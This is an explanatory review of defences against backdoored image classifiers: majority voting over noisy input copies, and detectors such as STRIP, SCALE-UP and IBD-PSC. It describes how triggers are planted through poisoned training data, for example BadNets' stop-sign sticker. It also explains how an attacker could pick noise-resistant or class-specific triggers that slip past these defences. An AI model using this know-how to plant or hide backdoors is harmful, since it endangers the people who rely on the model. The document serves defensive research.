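# Majority voting over noisy copies of an input as a defence against backdoored models

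## Backdoors, triggers and the noise-and-vote wrapper

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker adds to a machine-learning model, either during training or by tampering with the finished model. A particular pattern in the input, called the trigger, activates it. The trigger can be a sticker, a few bright pixels or a pair of glasses. The model is usually a classifier, which gives each input one label from a fixed list. The attacker picks one of those labels, the target class, that the model should give to every input containing the trigger. On all other inputs, the model is about as accurate as one without a backdoor.

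The noise-and-vote wrapper is one of dozens of proposed defences against backdoors. It leaves the model unchanged and puts a small piece of code around it. The code makes many copies of each input, adds fresh random noise to every copy, runs them all through the model and returns the most common label. The noise is meant to spoil the trigger in most copies while leaving the rest of the picture readable.

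### The stop sign and the sticky note

The standard example of a backdoor is still the one in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). Gu and colleagues trained a network to find US traffic signs in photographs and classify them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. They added pictures of stop signs to the training data, each with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note pasted on, and labelled them "speed limit". The trained network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. When the researchers stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

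An attacker in this position cannot add a separate trigger detector to the network, because the customer usually specifies its architecture. The same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) must therefore be used for both ordinary sign reading and trigger detection. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in a late layer that became active only when the trigger was in the picture. But they found them by comparing the network's activity with and without the trigger, which requires having the trigger.

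The customer has only a test set, and the backdoored network passed. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for an honestly trained network. Accuracy on speed-limit signs fell more, from 88.3% to 82.9%, but a customer without the honest network for comparison would have no reason to find that odd. A bigger test set would not help, because it would still contain no triggered images. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports the same pattern in several kinds of classifier. The backdoors worked on 96.7% to 100% of triggered images, while accuracy on ordinary handwritten digits never changed by more than 1.15 percentage points.

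Customers cannot always find a backdoor by inspecting the weights instead. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved that for one class of deep networks, a trainer can plant a backdoor that leaves the weights statistically almost indistinguishable from those of an honestly trained network. No test of the weights can reliably tell the two apart, however much computing power it uses. This backdoor lets the trainer change any input a great deal and still get nearly the same output, whereas the sticky note forces a chosen label. The proof therefore does not show that the stop-sign attack is undetectable, but it does rule out any general guarantee that a user with the full weights can find whatever the trainer hid there.

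### A wrapper for someone who cannot look inside

Sarkar, Alkindi and Maniatakos (2020), in *Backdoor Suppression in Neural Networks using Input Fuzzing and Majority Voting*, designed the wrapper for a "naïve user" who lacks the computers to train a large network, sends the data to a cloud service and accepts the returned model if it reaches the agreed test accuracy. This user may not understand the model in detail, does not know whether it has a backdoor and cannot test for triggers. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in their survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, put people who download a ready-made model in much the same position. Such users went to an outside supplier because they lacked expertise or computing power, so a defence that requires them to retrain the model, or to train others for comparison, is of little use to them.

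The wrapper requires only that the user can run the model. It works as follows:

1. Copy the input n times.
2. Add fresh random noise to each copy. For an image, this means adding a random number to each pixel value; the standard deviation of those numbers is the noise level, σ. A copy with its noise is a replica.
3. Classify every replica with the unchanged model.
4. Count how many replicas received each label.
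5. Return the label with the most votes.

The defender has to choose n and σ beforehand, and no formula gives the right values. Sarkar and colleagues made their own dummy triggers, plotted accuracy on images with these triggers against noise strength, and kept the kinds of noise that suppressed most of the triggers. They assumed that a triggered image contains more genuine features than malicious ones, so noise would suppress the malicious features while leaving enough of the genuine ones intact. Most of the later disagreement is about whether this assumption holds, and for which triggers.

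Gao and colleagues class the wrapper as "blind" removal because it treats every input to every model alike, without checking for a backdoor or a trigger. The user therefore doesn't have to detect an attack first. However, an ordinary photograph given to a model with no backdoor gets as much noise as one containing a trigger, so the wrapper can reduce accuracy on inputs that needed no defence.

### What the vote estimates

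Call the classifier f and the input x. The vote share of a label c is the probability that a random replica of x receives that label:

p_c(x) = P(f(x + noise) = c)

The shares of all the labels add up to 1. For a stop sign with a yellow note on it, they might be 0.60 for "stop", 0.30 for "speed limit" and 0.10 for "warning". The wrapper can't see these shares, so it estimates each one from the fraction of its n votes that go to that label. The vote is meant to find the label with the largest share. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) defines its "smoothed" classifier in the same way, with bell-curve (Gaussian) noise. It uses the shares to derive a certified radius, a size of input change below which the label with the largest share provably stays the same.

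A finite vote can pick the wrong label by bad luck. To see how often, take the two labels with the largest shares, A and B, and let μ = p_A(x) − p_B(x) be A's lead. Score each replica +1 if the model labels it A, −1 if it labels it B, and 0 otherwise. The average score over many replicas tends to μ, and B draws level with A or overtakes it only if the average over the n actual replicas comes out at zero or below. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent, bounded quantities strays from its expected value, puts the probability of that at no more than

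exp(−nμ²/2)

With a lead of 0.10, the bound is about 0.61 at n = 100, which is too weak to be much use, and about 0.007 at n = 1,000. With m possible labels, any of the m − 1 others could win instead, so the bound on the probability of a wrong winner becomes (m − 1)exp(−nμ²/2). For ten labels, a lead of 0.10 and 1,000 replicas, this is about 0.06. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, and Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BARS*, use this formula for votes among repeated answers from a language model, where the mathematics is identical.

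The argument needs the votes to be independent. Once the image is fixed, they are, even though all the replicas come from that image and go through one model, because only the noise is random and the wrapper draws it afresh for each replica. Whatever the replicas have in common, including the trigger, is already reflected in the vote shares.

The bound is conservative. If A and B are the only labels and their shares are 0.55 and 0.45, the true chance that A fails to win outright is about 0.18 at n = 100 and below 0.001 at n = 1,000. The same 0.10 lead is more reliable when noise spreads the votes across many labels. With shares of 0.15 and 0.05, a sharper version of the bound that Li and Long give is about 0.07 for that pair after 100 votes.

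Whatever the counting rule, however, the number of replicas needed grows with the inverse square of the lead. Pushing the two-label bound below 1% takes 37 replicas when the lead is 0.5, 922 when it is 0.1 and about 23,000 when it is 0.02. Liu and colleagues proved, for two labels, that the number of samples must grow in this way for any method that certifies the winner.

In practice the winning class often leads by a wide margin. Cohen and colleagues let their version of the vote abstain when the count was too close to keep the risk of a wrong winner below 0.1%. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 replicas, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. But they had trained their network on noisy images. The wrapper's user has to use the model as it is, and a model that wasn't trained on noisy inputs may well produce closer votes.

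### What more replicas cannot do

The calculation so far concerns the label with the largest share, which may not be the true label. Suppose the true label is "stop", but a trigger survives the noise and gives "speed limit" a share of 0.55 and "stop" a share of 0.45. A single noisy copy would be labelled "stop" 45% of the time. With 100 replicas, "stop" wins the vote about 13% of the time, and with 1,000 it wins less than once in a thousand, so voting is less likely to give the correct answer than a single noisy run.

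This is the reverse case of Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a short proof that a majority is almost always right when each voter is right more than half the time, and almost always wrong when each is right less than half the time. Liu and colleagues point out that their rule identifies the most probable answer with the same confidence whether that answer is right or wrong.

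Using more noisy copies reduces only sampling error. Each class's expected share of the votes depends on the model, the image, the trigger and the noise, and the user controls only the noise. If the attacker's target class leads at a given noise level, the user can correct the vote within the wrapper only by changing the noise.

### Three measures

Three numbers describe how well a defence works.

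Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without a trigger that are labelled correctly. A drop in clean accuracy when the defence is added shows how much it harms performance in ordinary use.

Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that end up in the target class.

Restored accuracy is the share of triggered inputs that get their true label when the defence is in place. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, calls it robust accuracy.

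With more than two labels, a triggered input can escape the attacker's target class and still be mislabelled, so the attack success rate and the restored accuracy need not add up to 100%. Suppose the target class is "speed limit" and, after the vote, 100 triggered stop signs come out as 20 "speed limit", 45 "stop" and 35 "warning". The attack success rate is 20% and the restored accuracy is 45%. The other 35 signs escaped the target class but are still mislabelled. If the test leaves out images that already belong to the target class, the two rates add up to at most 100%, and any shortfall is the share of inputs in this third group.

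Noise can easily add to that group because it can destroy the trigger and the image together. A wrapper that added so much noise that the model labelled every picture "warning" would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless. Wu and colleagues measured the shortfall across many pairs of attacks and defences and found that it grew with the number of classes. It was smallest on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in 10 classes, and rose steadily across datasets with 43 classes (German traffic signs), 100 and 200. A defence tested only on ten-class data may therefore look better at recovering true labels than it would on data with more classes.

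Some attackers would be satisfied with the third group. Gu and colleagues also trained a network to give traffic signs a randomly chosen wrong label when the trigger was present, and it classified 1.3% of triggered signs correctly. A car approaching a junction is still in danger if it misreads a stop sign as a warning sign.

### Four views of what to do

Sarkar and colleagues use a majority vote because they expect noise to destroy a small trigger before it destroys the picture, which their 2020 experiments on small images were meant to show. Detection methods start from the opposite observation, that a trigger often keeps control of the label under disturbances that would change the label of an ordinary image. They reject inputs whose labels are unusually stable. A stricter approach, which builds on the work of Cohen and colleagues, relies on a noise vote only for changes to the input small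 enough for a theorem to cover. The remaining approach is to remove the cause, either by cutting the suspected trigger out of the input before the model receives it or by altering the model's weights until the backdoor no longer works.

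## The case for voting: noise destroys small triggers

The argument for the wrapper starts from Sarkar and colleagues' assumption that genuine features outnumber malicious ones. A photograph of a stop sign gives a network many cues to the right label, including the edges of the octagon, the red surface and the white letters. A small trigger gives it only the few pixels that the attacker changed. Noise disturbs all of these features, but the network can still recognise the sign from the genuine cues that survive, whereas it has no other cues to the attacker's label once noise disrupts the trigger.

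Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos (2020), two of whom helped design the wrapper, soon restated the premise a little differently. *FaceHack*, their paper on backdoors in face recognition, says that in a well-trained model the genuine features are more robust than the trigger's. This claim is about training and doesn't follow from the pixel count. A network can give one pixel as much weight as a hundred others if its training rewards this, and an attacker who runs the training decides what it rewards. The premise may well hold for the triggers that attackers usually plant, but only experiments can show whether it does.

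### An older vote against a different attack

Researchers used voting over noisy copies against adversarial examples before anyone used it against backdoors. Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker alters slightly, using calculations on the finished network, so that even an honestly trained model mislabels them. In *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, Cao and Gong (2017) took a picture of a 0 from MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and used three attack methods to make adversarial versions for each of the nine wrong digits. They made 10,000 noisy copies of each version, changing every pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. For most versions, the network correctly labelled the majority of the copies 0.

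Their explanation is that an adversarial example lies just past the boundary between two labels, because the attacker wants to change the picture as little as possible. Most of the pictures around it are still labelled correctly.

Cao and Gong set the noise level using 5,000 ordinary images and no attacks. They raised the noise in steps of 0.01 until the vote became less accurate than the bare network, and kept the last value before that, which was 0.3 for MNIST and 0.02 for the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. With 1,000 copies per image, the vote matched the bare network's accuracy on ordinary test images, at 99.4% on MNIST and 90.1% on CIFAR-10. One of the strongest attacks of the time, which keeps the overall change to the image small, succeeded every time against the bare network. Against the vote, it succeeded on 0.2% of attempts on MNIST and 2.6% on CIFAR-10.

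These encouraging results don't carry over to backdoors, because a backdoored model learned its trigger in training and nothing forces a triggered image to lie near a boundary. Distance from the boundary mattered a great deal in the 2017 experiments, where the attack again succeeded every time once it pushed its examples further across. This required 70% more change to the image on MNIST and 100% more on CIFAR-10.

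The vote was also weaker against attacks that change a few pixels a lot, as a white dot or small pattern does. One such attack still succeeded 53% of the time on MNIST and 78% on CIFAR-10, though another succeeded only 19% and 6% of the time. Sarkar and colleagues therefore needed their own evidence that voting works against backdoor triggers.

### Calibrating the noise on made-up triggers

Sarkar and colleagues made dummy triggers so that a defender who doesn't have the real trigger can estimate how much noise will stop it. The defender stamps a dummy trigger, such as a single dot or a small pattern, on a set of images, adds noise at increasing strengths and records how many images the model labels correctly at each strength. They call the resulting curve a fuzzing plot, after the practice of testing software with deliberately altered inputs. If the premise is right, the curve starts low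 because the trigger works, rises to a peak as the noise disrupts the trigger, and falls once the noise obscures the image itself, so the defender chooses the noise strength at the peak.

The plot can show suppression only if the model responds to the dummy trigger, so somebody must first train the model with a backdoor for that trigger. Without this training, the dot has no effect and the curve starts high. The naïve user for whom the wrapper is meant has neither the computers nor the expertise to do this. But Sarkar and colleagues state that the wrapper's design depends only on the dataset. If so, a specialist could instead train models with dummy backdoors on the same kind of data, find the best noise settings and give them to users, who would apply them to models they cannot inspect.

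The height of the curve is an average over images, and two different situations can produce the same height. Suppose that accuracy at the peak is 70%. Every triggered image may have a vote share of 0.7 for its true label, in which case a vote among 25 copies corrects at least 98% of them. Or the noise may disable the trigger in every copy of 70% of the images and in no copy of the rest. Voting then corrects 70%, no more than a single noisy copy would. Sarkar and colleagues also plotted accuracy for different numbers of copies, which can distinguish the two situations because extra copies raise accuracy only in the first. In both, voting depends on the noise disabling the trigger in most copies. In *FaceHack*, Sarkar and colleagues call a fuzzing plot with high accuracy a prerequisite for building the wrapper.

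The wrapper uses more than one kind of noise. Uniform noise changes each pixel by an amount drawn evenly from a fixed range. The fuzzing plots for Gaussian noise vary the mean of the bell curve, which makes the whole picture brighter or darker as well as grainier. Partial noise leaves some of the picture unchanged.

Sarkar and colleagues found that the plots differed slightly from one dummy trigger to another, so a setting chosen for one trigger may not suit the next. For example, if partial noise changes each pixel with probability one half, and a trigger fails as soon as one of its pixels changes, a five-pixel pattern survives in about 3% of copies but a single-pixel dot survives in 50%. A defender who had calibrated only on the pattern would judge partial noise effective but be poorly protected against the dot.

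For this reason the wrapper pools copies made with several of the best settings. If each setting contributes the same number of copies, a label's share of the pooled vote is the average of its shares under the separate settings. For example, if "speed limit" gets 0.6 of the votes under uniform noise and 0.2 under Gaussian noise, and "stop" gets the rest, "speed limit" gets 0.4 of the pooled vote and loses, although it would have won under uniform noise alone. Pooling protects against a bad choice of noise, though a sufficiently bad setting can also outweigh a good one.

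To apply these results to an unknown trigger, the defender has to assume that it responds to noise much as the dummy triggers did. That would be reasonable if the attacker had drawn the trigger at random from the same pool as the dummies. With nine dummies, there would then be a one in ten chance that the attacker's trigger needs more noise than all of them. But an attacker has no reason to draw at random, and one who knows about the wrapper can plant several candidates, test each against noise and keep the hardest to suppress. Adding more dummies of the same sort doesn't help against that attacker, who is looking for triggers outside the pool.

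### Nine in ten digits, half the photographs

Sarkar and colleagues tested the wrapper on "unknown" triggers, in networks of 5 and 50 layers. It raised accuracy on triggered images by 91.8 percentage points on MNIST and 50 points on CIFAR-10. A working backdoor leaves accuracy on triggered images near zero, so these gains are close to the restored accuracy. Gao and colleagues interpret them this way in their survey, as about 90% and 50% of triggered images regaining their true labels.

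The wrapper was also fast, taking at most 4.2 milliseconds with the copies running in parallel and 97.3 milliseconds with them running one after another. If those are times per image, a car at 50 km/h would travel about 6 centimetres during the faster run and 1.4 metres during the slower one. The slower time is about 23 times the faster one, which would fit a vote among roughly 23 copies. If 35% of noisy copies get a wrong label and 65% get the true one, the wrong label still wins a vote of that size about 7% of the time.

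Sarkar and colleagues report that the wrapper maintained accuracy on ordinary images from both datasets, although in *FaceHack* two of them found that noise reduced accuracy on faces so much that they judged the wrapper unsuitable. Cao and Gong's experiments make the reported accuracy believable for MNIST, where a network tolerated changes of up to 0.3 per pixel without any loss. On CIFAR-10, their network tolerated only 0.02, about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. These limits may not apply to the models in the 2020 tests, since noise tolerance varies between networks, but they suggest why the wrapper did so much better on digits. A thick white digit on a black background can withstand much more noise than a dot can, while a small colour photograph may withstand only slightly more.

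In *FaceHack*, Sarkar and colleagues also look back on the wrapper and say it cut the attack success rate to about 10% at most for small, localised, unchanging triggers on both datasets. (Elsewhere the paper uses "suppressed attack success rate" both for the attacks that still work and for the images that return to their true labels, but only the first meaning makes sense here, because the rate "drops" to 10%.) This figure seems to clash with the CIFAR-10 result, in which only half of the triggered photographs get their true label back.

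The rest probably went to other wrong labels. About 50% were restored and 10% were in the target class, so the remaining 40% must have received one of the other eight labels. On MNIST, 91.8% were restored, so at most about 8% could have gone to these other labels.

The 10% is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both datasets have ten classes and a model that noise had reduced to guessing would put 10% of images in the target class. The restored accuracy is better evidence, since guessing would restore only 10% of labels and the wrapper restored about half. Even so, the trigger may still have some influence. If half the images get their correct label and 10% get the target label, the remaining 40% are spread over eight labels, an average of 5% each. The target class would then receive twice as many images as the average for the other wrong labels.

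A trigger that works once in ten attempts is much less useful to an intruder who needs a door camera to recognise him as one particular employee, but an attacker who will accept any wrong label still succeeds about half the time.

The wrapper can also be used without knowing which classes a trigger affects. According to *FaceHack*, the wrapper's tests covered one-to-one attacks, in which the trigger redirects images of only one chosen class. For example, a sticker might make the model classify stop signs as speed-limit signs but have no effect on other signs. Such a backdoor is hard to notice because the model behaves normally on triggered images of every other class. Sarkar and colleagues note in the same paper that several well-known detection methods consider only all-to-one attacks, in which the trigger sends images of every class to the same target.

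### Triggers of five pixels

Gao and colleagues object mainly to the size of the triggers, which on MNIST covered at most five of an image's 784 pixels, or about 0.6%. They think the method is reasonable only under that condition, and they call the assumption behind it unrealistic. Tests of other defences had used much larger triggers. *FaceHack* reports that the largest trigger the detector Neural Cleanse caught on MNIST covered 39% of the image, and that the largest one another detector, ABS, was tested on covered 25%.

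The objection is stronger for larger images. A trigger covering the same 0.6% of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, a common input size for image classifiers, contains about 320 pixels. It would look just as small to a person, but it would no longer have only a few malicious features.

Attackers have reasons to keep triggers small, since a conspicuous one invites someone to remove the sticker or question the photograph. In *FaceHack*, Sarkar and colleagues list small size as one of three traits that most published triggers share. Some triggers are also far more fragile than a white dot. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) tested plain noise, without a vote, on backdoors that depend on small numerical differences between the processors running the model. The backdoors survived changes of up to about 1,000 units in the last place, the steps between neighbouring numbers in a computer's arithmetic,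 and failed rapidly beyond that. For a value near 1 in the usual 32-bit format, a thousand such steps amount to roughly 0.0001, much less than one brightness step in an image file, so a defender could add many times that much noise without anyone seeing it.

But *FaceHack* itself undermines this reply as a general claim. Its triggers include photo filters that make a face look older, younger, made-up or smiling, and they alter between 78% and 88% of the image. People see such filters on social media every day and don't find them suspicious. An attacker needs a trigger that goes unnoticed, and such triggers are often small but don't have to be.

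Noise can also defeat a large trigger. In the same paper, it returned every test image with the "young age" filter to its true label, even though the filter changes 79% of the picture. Sarkar and colleagues explain that the filter smooths the face and that noise restores what the smoothing removed. The noise level required badly damaged accuracy on unfiltered faces, so this result doesn't make the wrapper practical. But it suggests that Gao and colleagues overstate their case when they say a trigger must be small to be suppressed at all.

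Gao and colleagues' other objection, that the noise level and the number of copies come from trial and error and are not generic, is harder to answer. Searching for settings is acceptable in itself, and Cao and Gong also found their noise range that way, but they needed only ordinary images, which any user has. The dummy-trigger search depends on a guess about what attackers will do, and it has to be repeated for each new dataset. Sarkar and colleagues can fairly reply that anyone with the means to train a model can repeat the search, but they can't guarantee that the resulting settings will suit a trigger unlike the ones used to find them.

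Gao and colleagues also rate the wrapper as less effective than methods that inspect inputs while the model is running. The two are not fully comparable, because an inspector that flags a suspicious input gives the user a warning but no label. Cao and Gong had already noted that detectors of adversarial examples leave someone to deal with the flagged inputs, probably by labelling them by hand, which a self-driving car has no time for. A user who needs an answer for every image may prefer a vote, even if it restores only half the correct labels. A warning is more useful when someone can act on it, such as a guard who can ask a person at the door to take off their glasses.

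## The case for detection: triggers survive noise better than images do

An attacker wants the yellow note to work on every stop sign, whether in rain, at dusk or half hidden by a branch. Training that achieves this makes the model ignore the rest of the picture whenever the trigger is present, so even large changes there, including random noise, can leave the label unchanged. On this reasoning, most noisy copies of a triggered stop sign would still be classified as "speed limit", and a vote among them would return the attacker's label. But the same stability makes the trigger detectable, because an ordinary photograph's label changes once the image is disturbed enough. A defender could therefore measure how stable each input's label is under noise and reject inputs whose labels are too stable.

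### Blending in other pictures

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, built the best-known detector of this kind. Yansong Gao also led the 2020 survey that rated the wrapper below methods that inspect inputs, so the survey was partly comparing the wrapper with its lead author's own method. STRIP disturbs the input with other photographs, which is rougher treatment than noise:

1. Draw N images at random from a small set of clean ones that the user has kept.
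2. Lay each of them over a copy of the incoming image, so that both show through.
3. Run the N blends and the original image through the unchanged model.
4. Compute how uncertain the model is about the blends.
5. If it is less uncertain than a set threshold, refuse the input. Otherwise, return the label of the original image.

Detection has an advantage over voting because its last step takes the label from the undisturbed image. The detector can therefore use disturbances that would ruin the accuracy of a vote. Ordinary users are affected only when it wrongly refuses their inputs.

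In one of the paper's examples, Gao and colleagues blended a handwritten 8 separately with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, and the model gave the blends different labels. When the same 8 had a small white square in the corner, the trigger for target class "7", the model labelled every blend "7".

STRIP measures uncertainty as Shannon entropy. If the model gives label i the probability y_i for one blend, the entropy of that blend in bits is

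H = −Σ y_i log₂ y_i

The entropy H is zero when the model is certain of one label, and 3.32 bits when it spreads its probability evenly over ten. STRIP's score for the input is the average of H over all N blends. Suppose the model sees a blend of a clean 8 and gives "8" a probability of 0.5, and "3" and "5" 0.25 each. The entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. With the trigger present, the model might give "7" a probability of 0.999 and one other label 0.001, for an entropy of about 0.011 bits. If the other blends have similar entropies, any threshold between these two values separates the clean input from the triggered one.

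The argument is about labels changing between blends, but the formula measures the model's uncertainty within each blend. A model that confidently labelled one blend "5" and the next "3" would score close to zero, just as if a trigger were present. Something like this seems to happen on MNIST, where clean digits scored only 0.196 bits on average, about the entropy of a 97-to-3 split between two labels. STRIP still worked there because triggered digits scored even lower.

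The user needs only clean images to set the threshold. The user computes their scores, assumes the scores follow a bell curve and chooses a false rejection rate, the share of clean inputs that the detector will reject. For a rate of 1%, the threshold is about 2.3 standard deviations below the average score. The user doesn't have to guess what the trigger looks like, as the wrapper's calibration on dummy triggers requires.

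Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images for each trigger, with 100 blends per image. At a false rejection rate of 1%, STRIP caught every triggered image on CIFAR-10 (two triggers), on German traffic signs (one trigger) and on MNIST when the trigger was a heart as large as the digit. It missed 1.85% of MNIST digits with a nine-pixel square, so the paper's headline false acceptance rate of below 1% is an average. STRIP also caught every image with a faint Hello Kitty picture laid over the whole of it, so the trigger size that worried the wrapper's critics did not prevent detection.

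The weakest result came from a tiny trigger on simple digits, which is close to the setting where voting restored nine labels in ten. Perhaps a disturbance can destroy a pattern of a few pixels but not a larger one. If so, the two camps are describing different triggers. Many of STRIP's misses may also be harmless. In a test with a shallower network, the network did not assign the target class to most of the triggered images that STRIP missed.

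### The calm around a triggered image

Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Smoothing*, tested the premise with Gaussian noise, so their results bear directly on the vote. For each image, they compute the entropy of its vote shares, p_c(x):

W(x) = −Σ p_c(x) log p_c(x)

W is zero when the vote is unanimous. For the stop sign, with vote shares of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, it is about 1.3 bits. In experiments, 250 noisy copies per image gave a steady value of W.

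Grosse and colleagues found that a backdoored network's predictions on triggered images are stable under noise. This contradicted a common guess at the time, that a triggered image lies close to images of its true class, as adversarial examples do, and that a little noise could tip it back. They trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, with a trigger that worked 99% of the time, and compared 25 triggered test images with 25 clean ones. W was much lower for the triggered images, especially at low noise levels. A similar pattern that the network had never seen in training did not lower W in this way, so the stability came from the learned trigger and not just from having a patch in the corner.

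Triggers that worked more often also tended to be more stable. Across 17 backdoored networks trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between the average W and the trigger's success rate was −0.77. On Fashion-MNIST, with a trigger that makes the network label each class as the next one in the list, the correlation was −0.58 across 79 combinations of backdoor and class. An attacker who trains in the ordinary way and wants a reliable trigger will therefore tend to get a stable one.

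Part of this relationship is almost automatic, because if a trigger fails on a third of the images, those images may well behave like clean ones and raise the average W. A correlation of −0.58 accounts for only about a third of the variation, so triggers that succeeded equally often could still differ a good deal in stability. Grosse and colleagues also deliberately stopped training the CIFAR-10 networks early, at about 60% accuracy on clean images. When a network classifies clean images with low confidence, noise easily changes its predictions, which may exaggerate the contrast with triggered images.

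Grosse and colleagues obtained areas under the ROC curve, a common measure of detectors, of 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on Fashion-MNIST. The area is the probability that the detector rates a random triggered case as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, each case was a whole batch of images, and the Levene test they used compares how widely W varies within two batches. Someone checking a single face at a door has no batch, and these figures don't show how often W would give the wrong result for one picture.

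The same test showed that stability does not prove that a model has a backdoor. The detector Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that sends every image to a chosen class. Grosse and colleagues ran it for each class on both clean and backdoored networks. The patterns it found moved every training image to the chosen class, and the Levene test flagged all of them, although no network had trained on them. This weakens Gao and colleagues' claim that a suspiciously stable input makes a backdoor very likely. The finding matters less to a user who only wants to refuse hostile inputs, since someone who computes such a pattern and adds it to an image is also an attacker.

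Not every hostile pattern is stable under noise. Universal perturbations, which make a model misclassify many images but not necessarily as the same class, gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.05 on CIFAR-10, meaning that the clean images were more stable. The area on Fashion-MNIST was 0.56, which is close to chance.

### Corrupting the image, brightening it, or amplifying the model

Later detectors keep the principle but change the disturbance. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (2023) introduced TeCo, which applies several kinds of damage, such as blur, and compares their effects. As *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) summarises the idea, a clean image is about equally robust to different kinds of damage, while a triggered image may keep the target label under one kind and lose it under another. TeCo therefore assumes only that a trigger's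 robustness varies with the kind of damage, not that triggers are tougher than images. This assumption is weaker than either camp's and allows for triggers that noise destroys.

In *SCALE-UP*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) brighten the image instead. They make five copies, with every pixel value multiplied by 3, 5, 7, 9 or 11 and capped at the maximum. The score is the fraction of copies that keep the original label, and the method refuses the input if the score is above the threshold. It needs only the model's labels, while STRIP also needs its probabilities. They proved, for a simplified model, that a triggered image keeps its label under this scaling as the number of poisoned training images approaches the number of clean ones. Real attackers poison far fewer, but in an experiment with 0.4% of the training data poisoned, the area under the ROC curve was still above 0.95 for the triggered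 images that reached the target class.

Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024) point out in *IBD-PSC* that, because pixel values are cut off at a maximum, brightening turns large areas of a picture white, and a white trigger can vanish into them. A clean image that is mostly black and white hardly changes, so it looks suspiciously stable. With a simple patch backdoor on CIFAR-10, SCALE-UP wrongly flagged 29% of clean images from other classes and 73% of clean images from the target class. In a face-recognition system, the detector would refuse the person the attacker wants to impersonate more often than anyone else.

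Hou and colleagues alter the model instead of the image. Their method, IBD-PSC, uses the batch normalisation layers found in many networks, which rescale the signals passing through them. It makes five versions of the model, multiplying the parameters of the last few of these layers by 1.5. The first version alters just enough layers to get more than 60% of a small set of clean images wrong, and each later version alters one more. IBD-PSC then averages the five versions' confidence in the label the original model predicted, and flags the image if the average is above 0.9. Triggers usually still work on the altered models, and the area under the ROC curve was at least 0.97 for each of the seven attacks in the paper's main comparison on CIFAR-10. The user needs about 100 clean images and the ability to edit the model's weights, but doesn't have to train anything.

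### How these detectors do now

STRIP's 2019 results have not held up against newer attacks. In *TED++*, Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested STRIP, SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC against nine attacks. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for six of the attacks, first on CIFAR-10 and then on German traffic signs.

| Attack | How the trigger works | STRIP | SCALE-UP | IBD-PSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
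| BadNets | fixed patch | 0.64 / 0.95 | 0.96 / 0.90 | 1.00 / 0.96 |
| Blend | faint picture over the whole image | 0.74 / 0.92 | 0.69 / 0.62 | 1.00 / 0.91 |
| WaNet | slight warping of the whole image | 0.46 / 0.46 | 0.72 / 0.30 | 0.97 / 0.89 |
| IAD | pattern that differs for each image | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.97 / 0.90 | 1.00 / 0.96 |
| TaCT | works only on chosen classes | 0.46 / 0.43 | 0.60 / 0.50 | 0.83 / 0.49 |
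| SSDT | differs for each image and works only on chosen classes | 0.49 / 0.51 | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.53 |

STRIP does no better than chance on WaNet, TaCT and SSDT. Gao and colleagues had already concluded that it was not effective against triggers that work only on some classes. Their test trigger made the model classify images from seven CIFAR-10 classes as "horse" but mostly left ships and trucks alone, and the scores of clean and triggered images overlapped. This is probably because such a trigger needs the features of its chosen classes, and blending in a picture of something else dilutes them. Plain noise doesn't introduce a second class, so it may expose some triggers that blending misses. Grosse and colleagues' correlation on Fashion-MNIST supports this, since it came from a trigger whose effect depended on the true class.

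A trigger that changes from image to image is less of a problem in itself. STRIP detected IAD, which uses such triggers, almost perfectly, perhaps because each pattern still dominates the image that carries it. It did badly against ISSBA, which hides a faint and different pattern in every image. Guo and colleagues measured an area under the ROC curve of 0.50 for STRIP against ISSBA, and Hou and colleagues measured 0.36. Blending images may obscure the faint pattern.

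The individual scores are unreliable. For STRIP against the plain patch on CIFAR-10, the easiest case, Guo and colleagues report 0.99, Hou and colleagues 0.93 and Le and colleagues 0.64. For SCALE-UP against WaNet on the same images, Guo and colleagues report about 0.92 for their own method, and the other two groups 0.67 and 0.72. All three papers propose a new detector and use older ones as baselines. Small differences between methods mean little here, but the failures on class-specific triggers are too consistent to dismiss.

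Results from 2026 fit the same pattern. *IDEA* (2026) tested STRIP on AI agents that operate a computer through its screen. STRIP caught 93.7% of the steps with a patch trigger, at a false alarm rate of 1.1%, but no more than 16.9% for any other type of trigger. SCALE-UP raised no alarms because its score can take only a few values, and the researchers' 1% target for false alarms put the threshold at the highest one. In *When the World Lies* (2026), which studied models that predict how a robot's surroundings will change, STRIP's area was 1.00 for a patch and 0.72 for a trigger added faintly across the image, because blending washed out the faint trigger. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026), which compares how visible different attacks are, also considers input screening suited to visible patches and expects it to miss subtle triggers.

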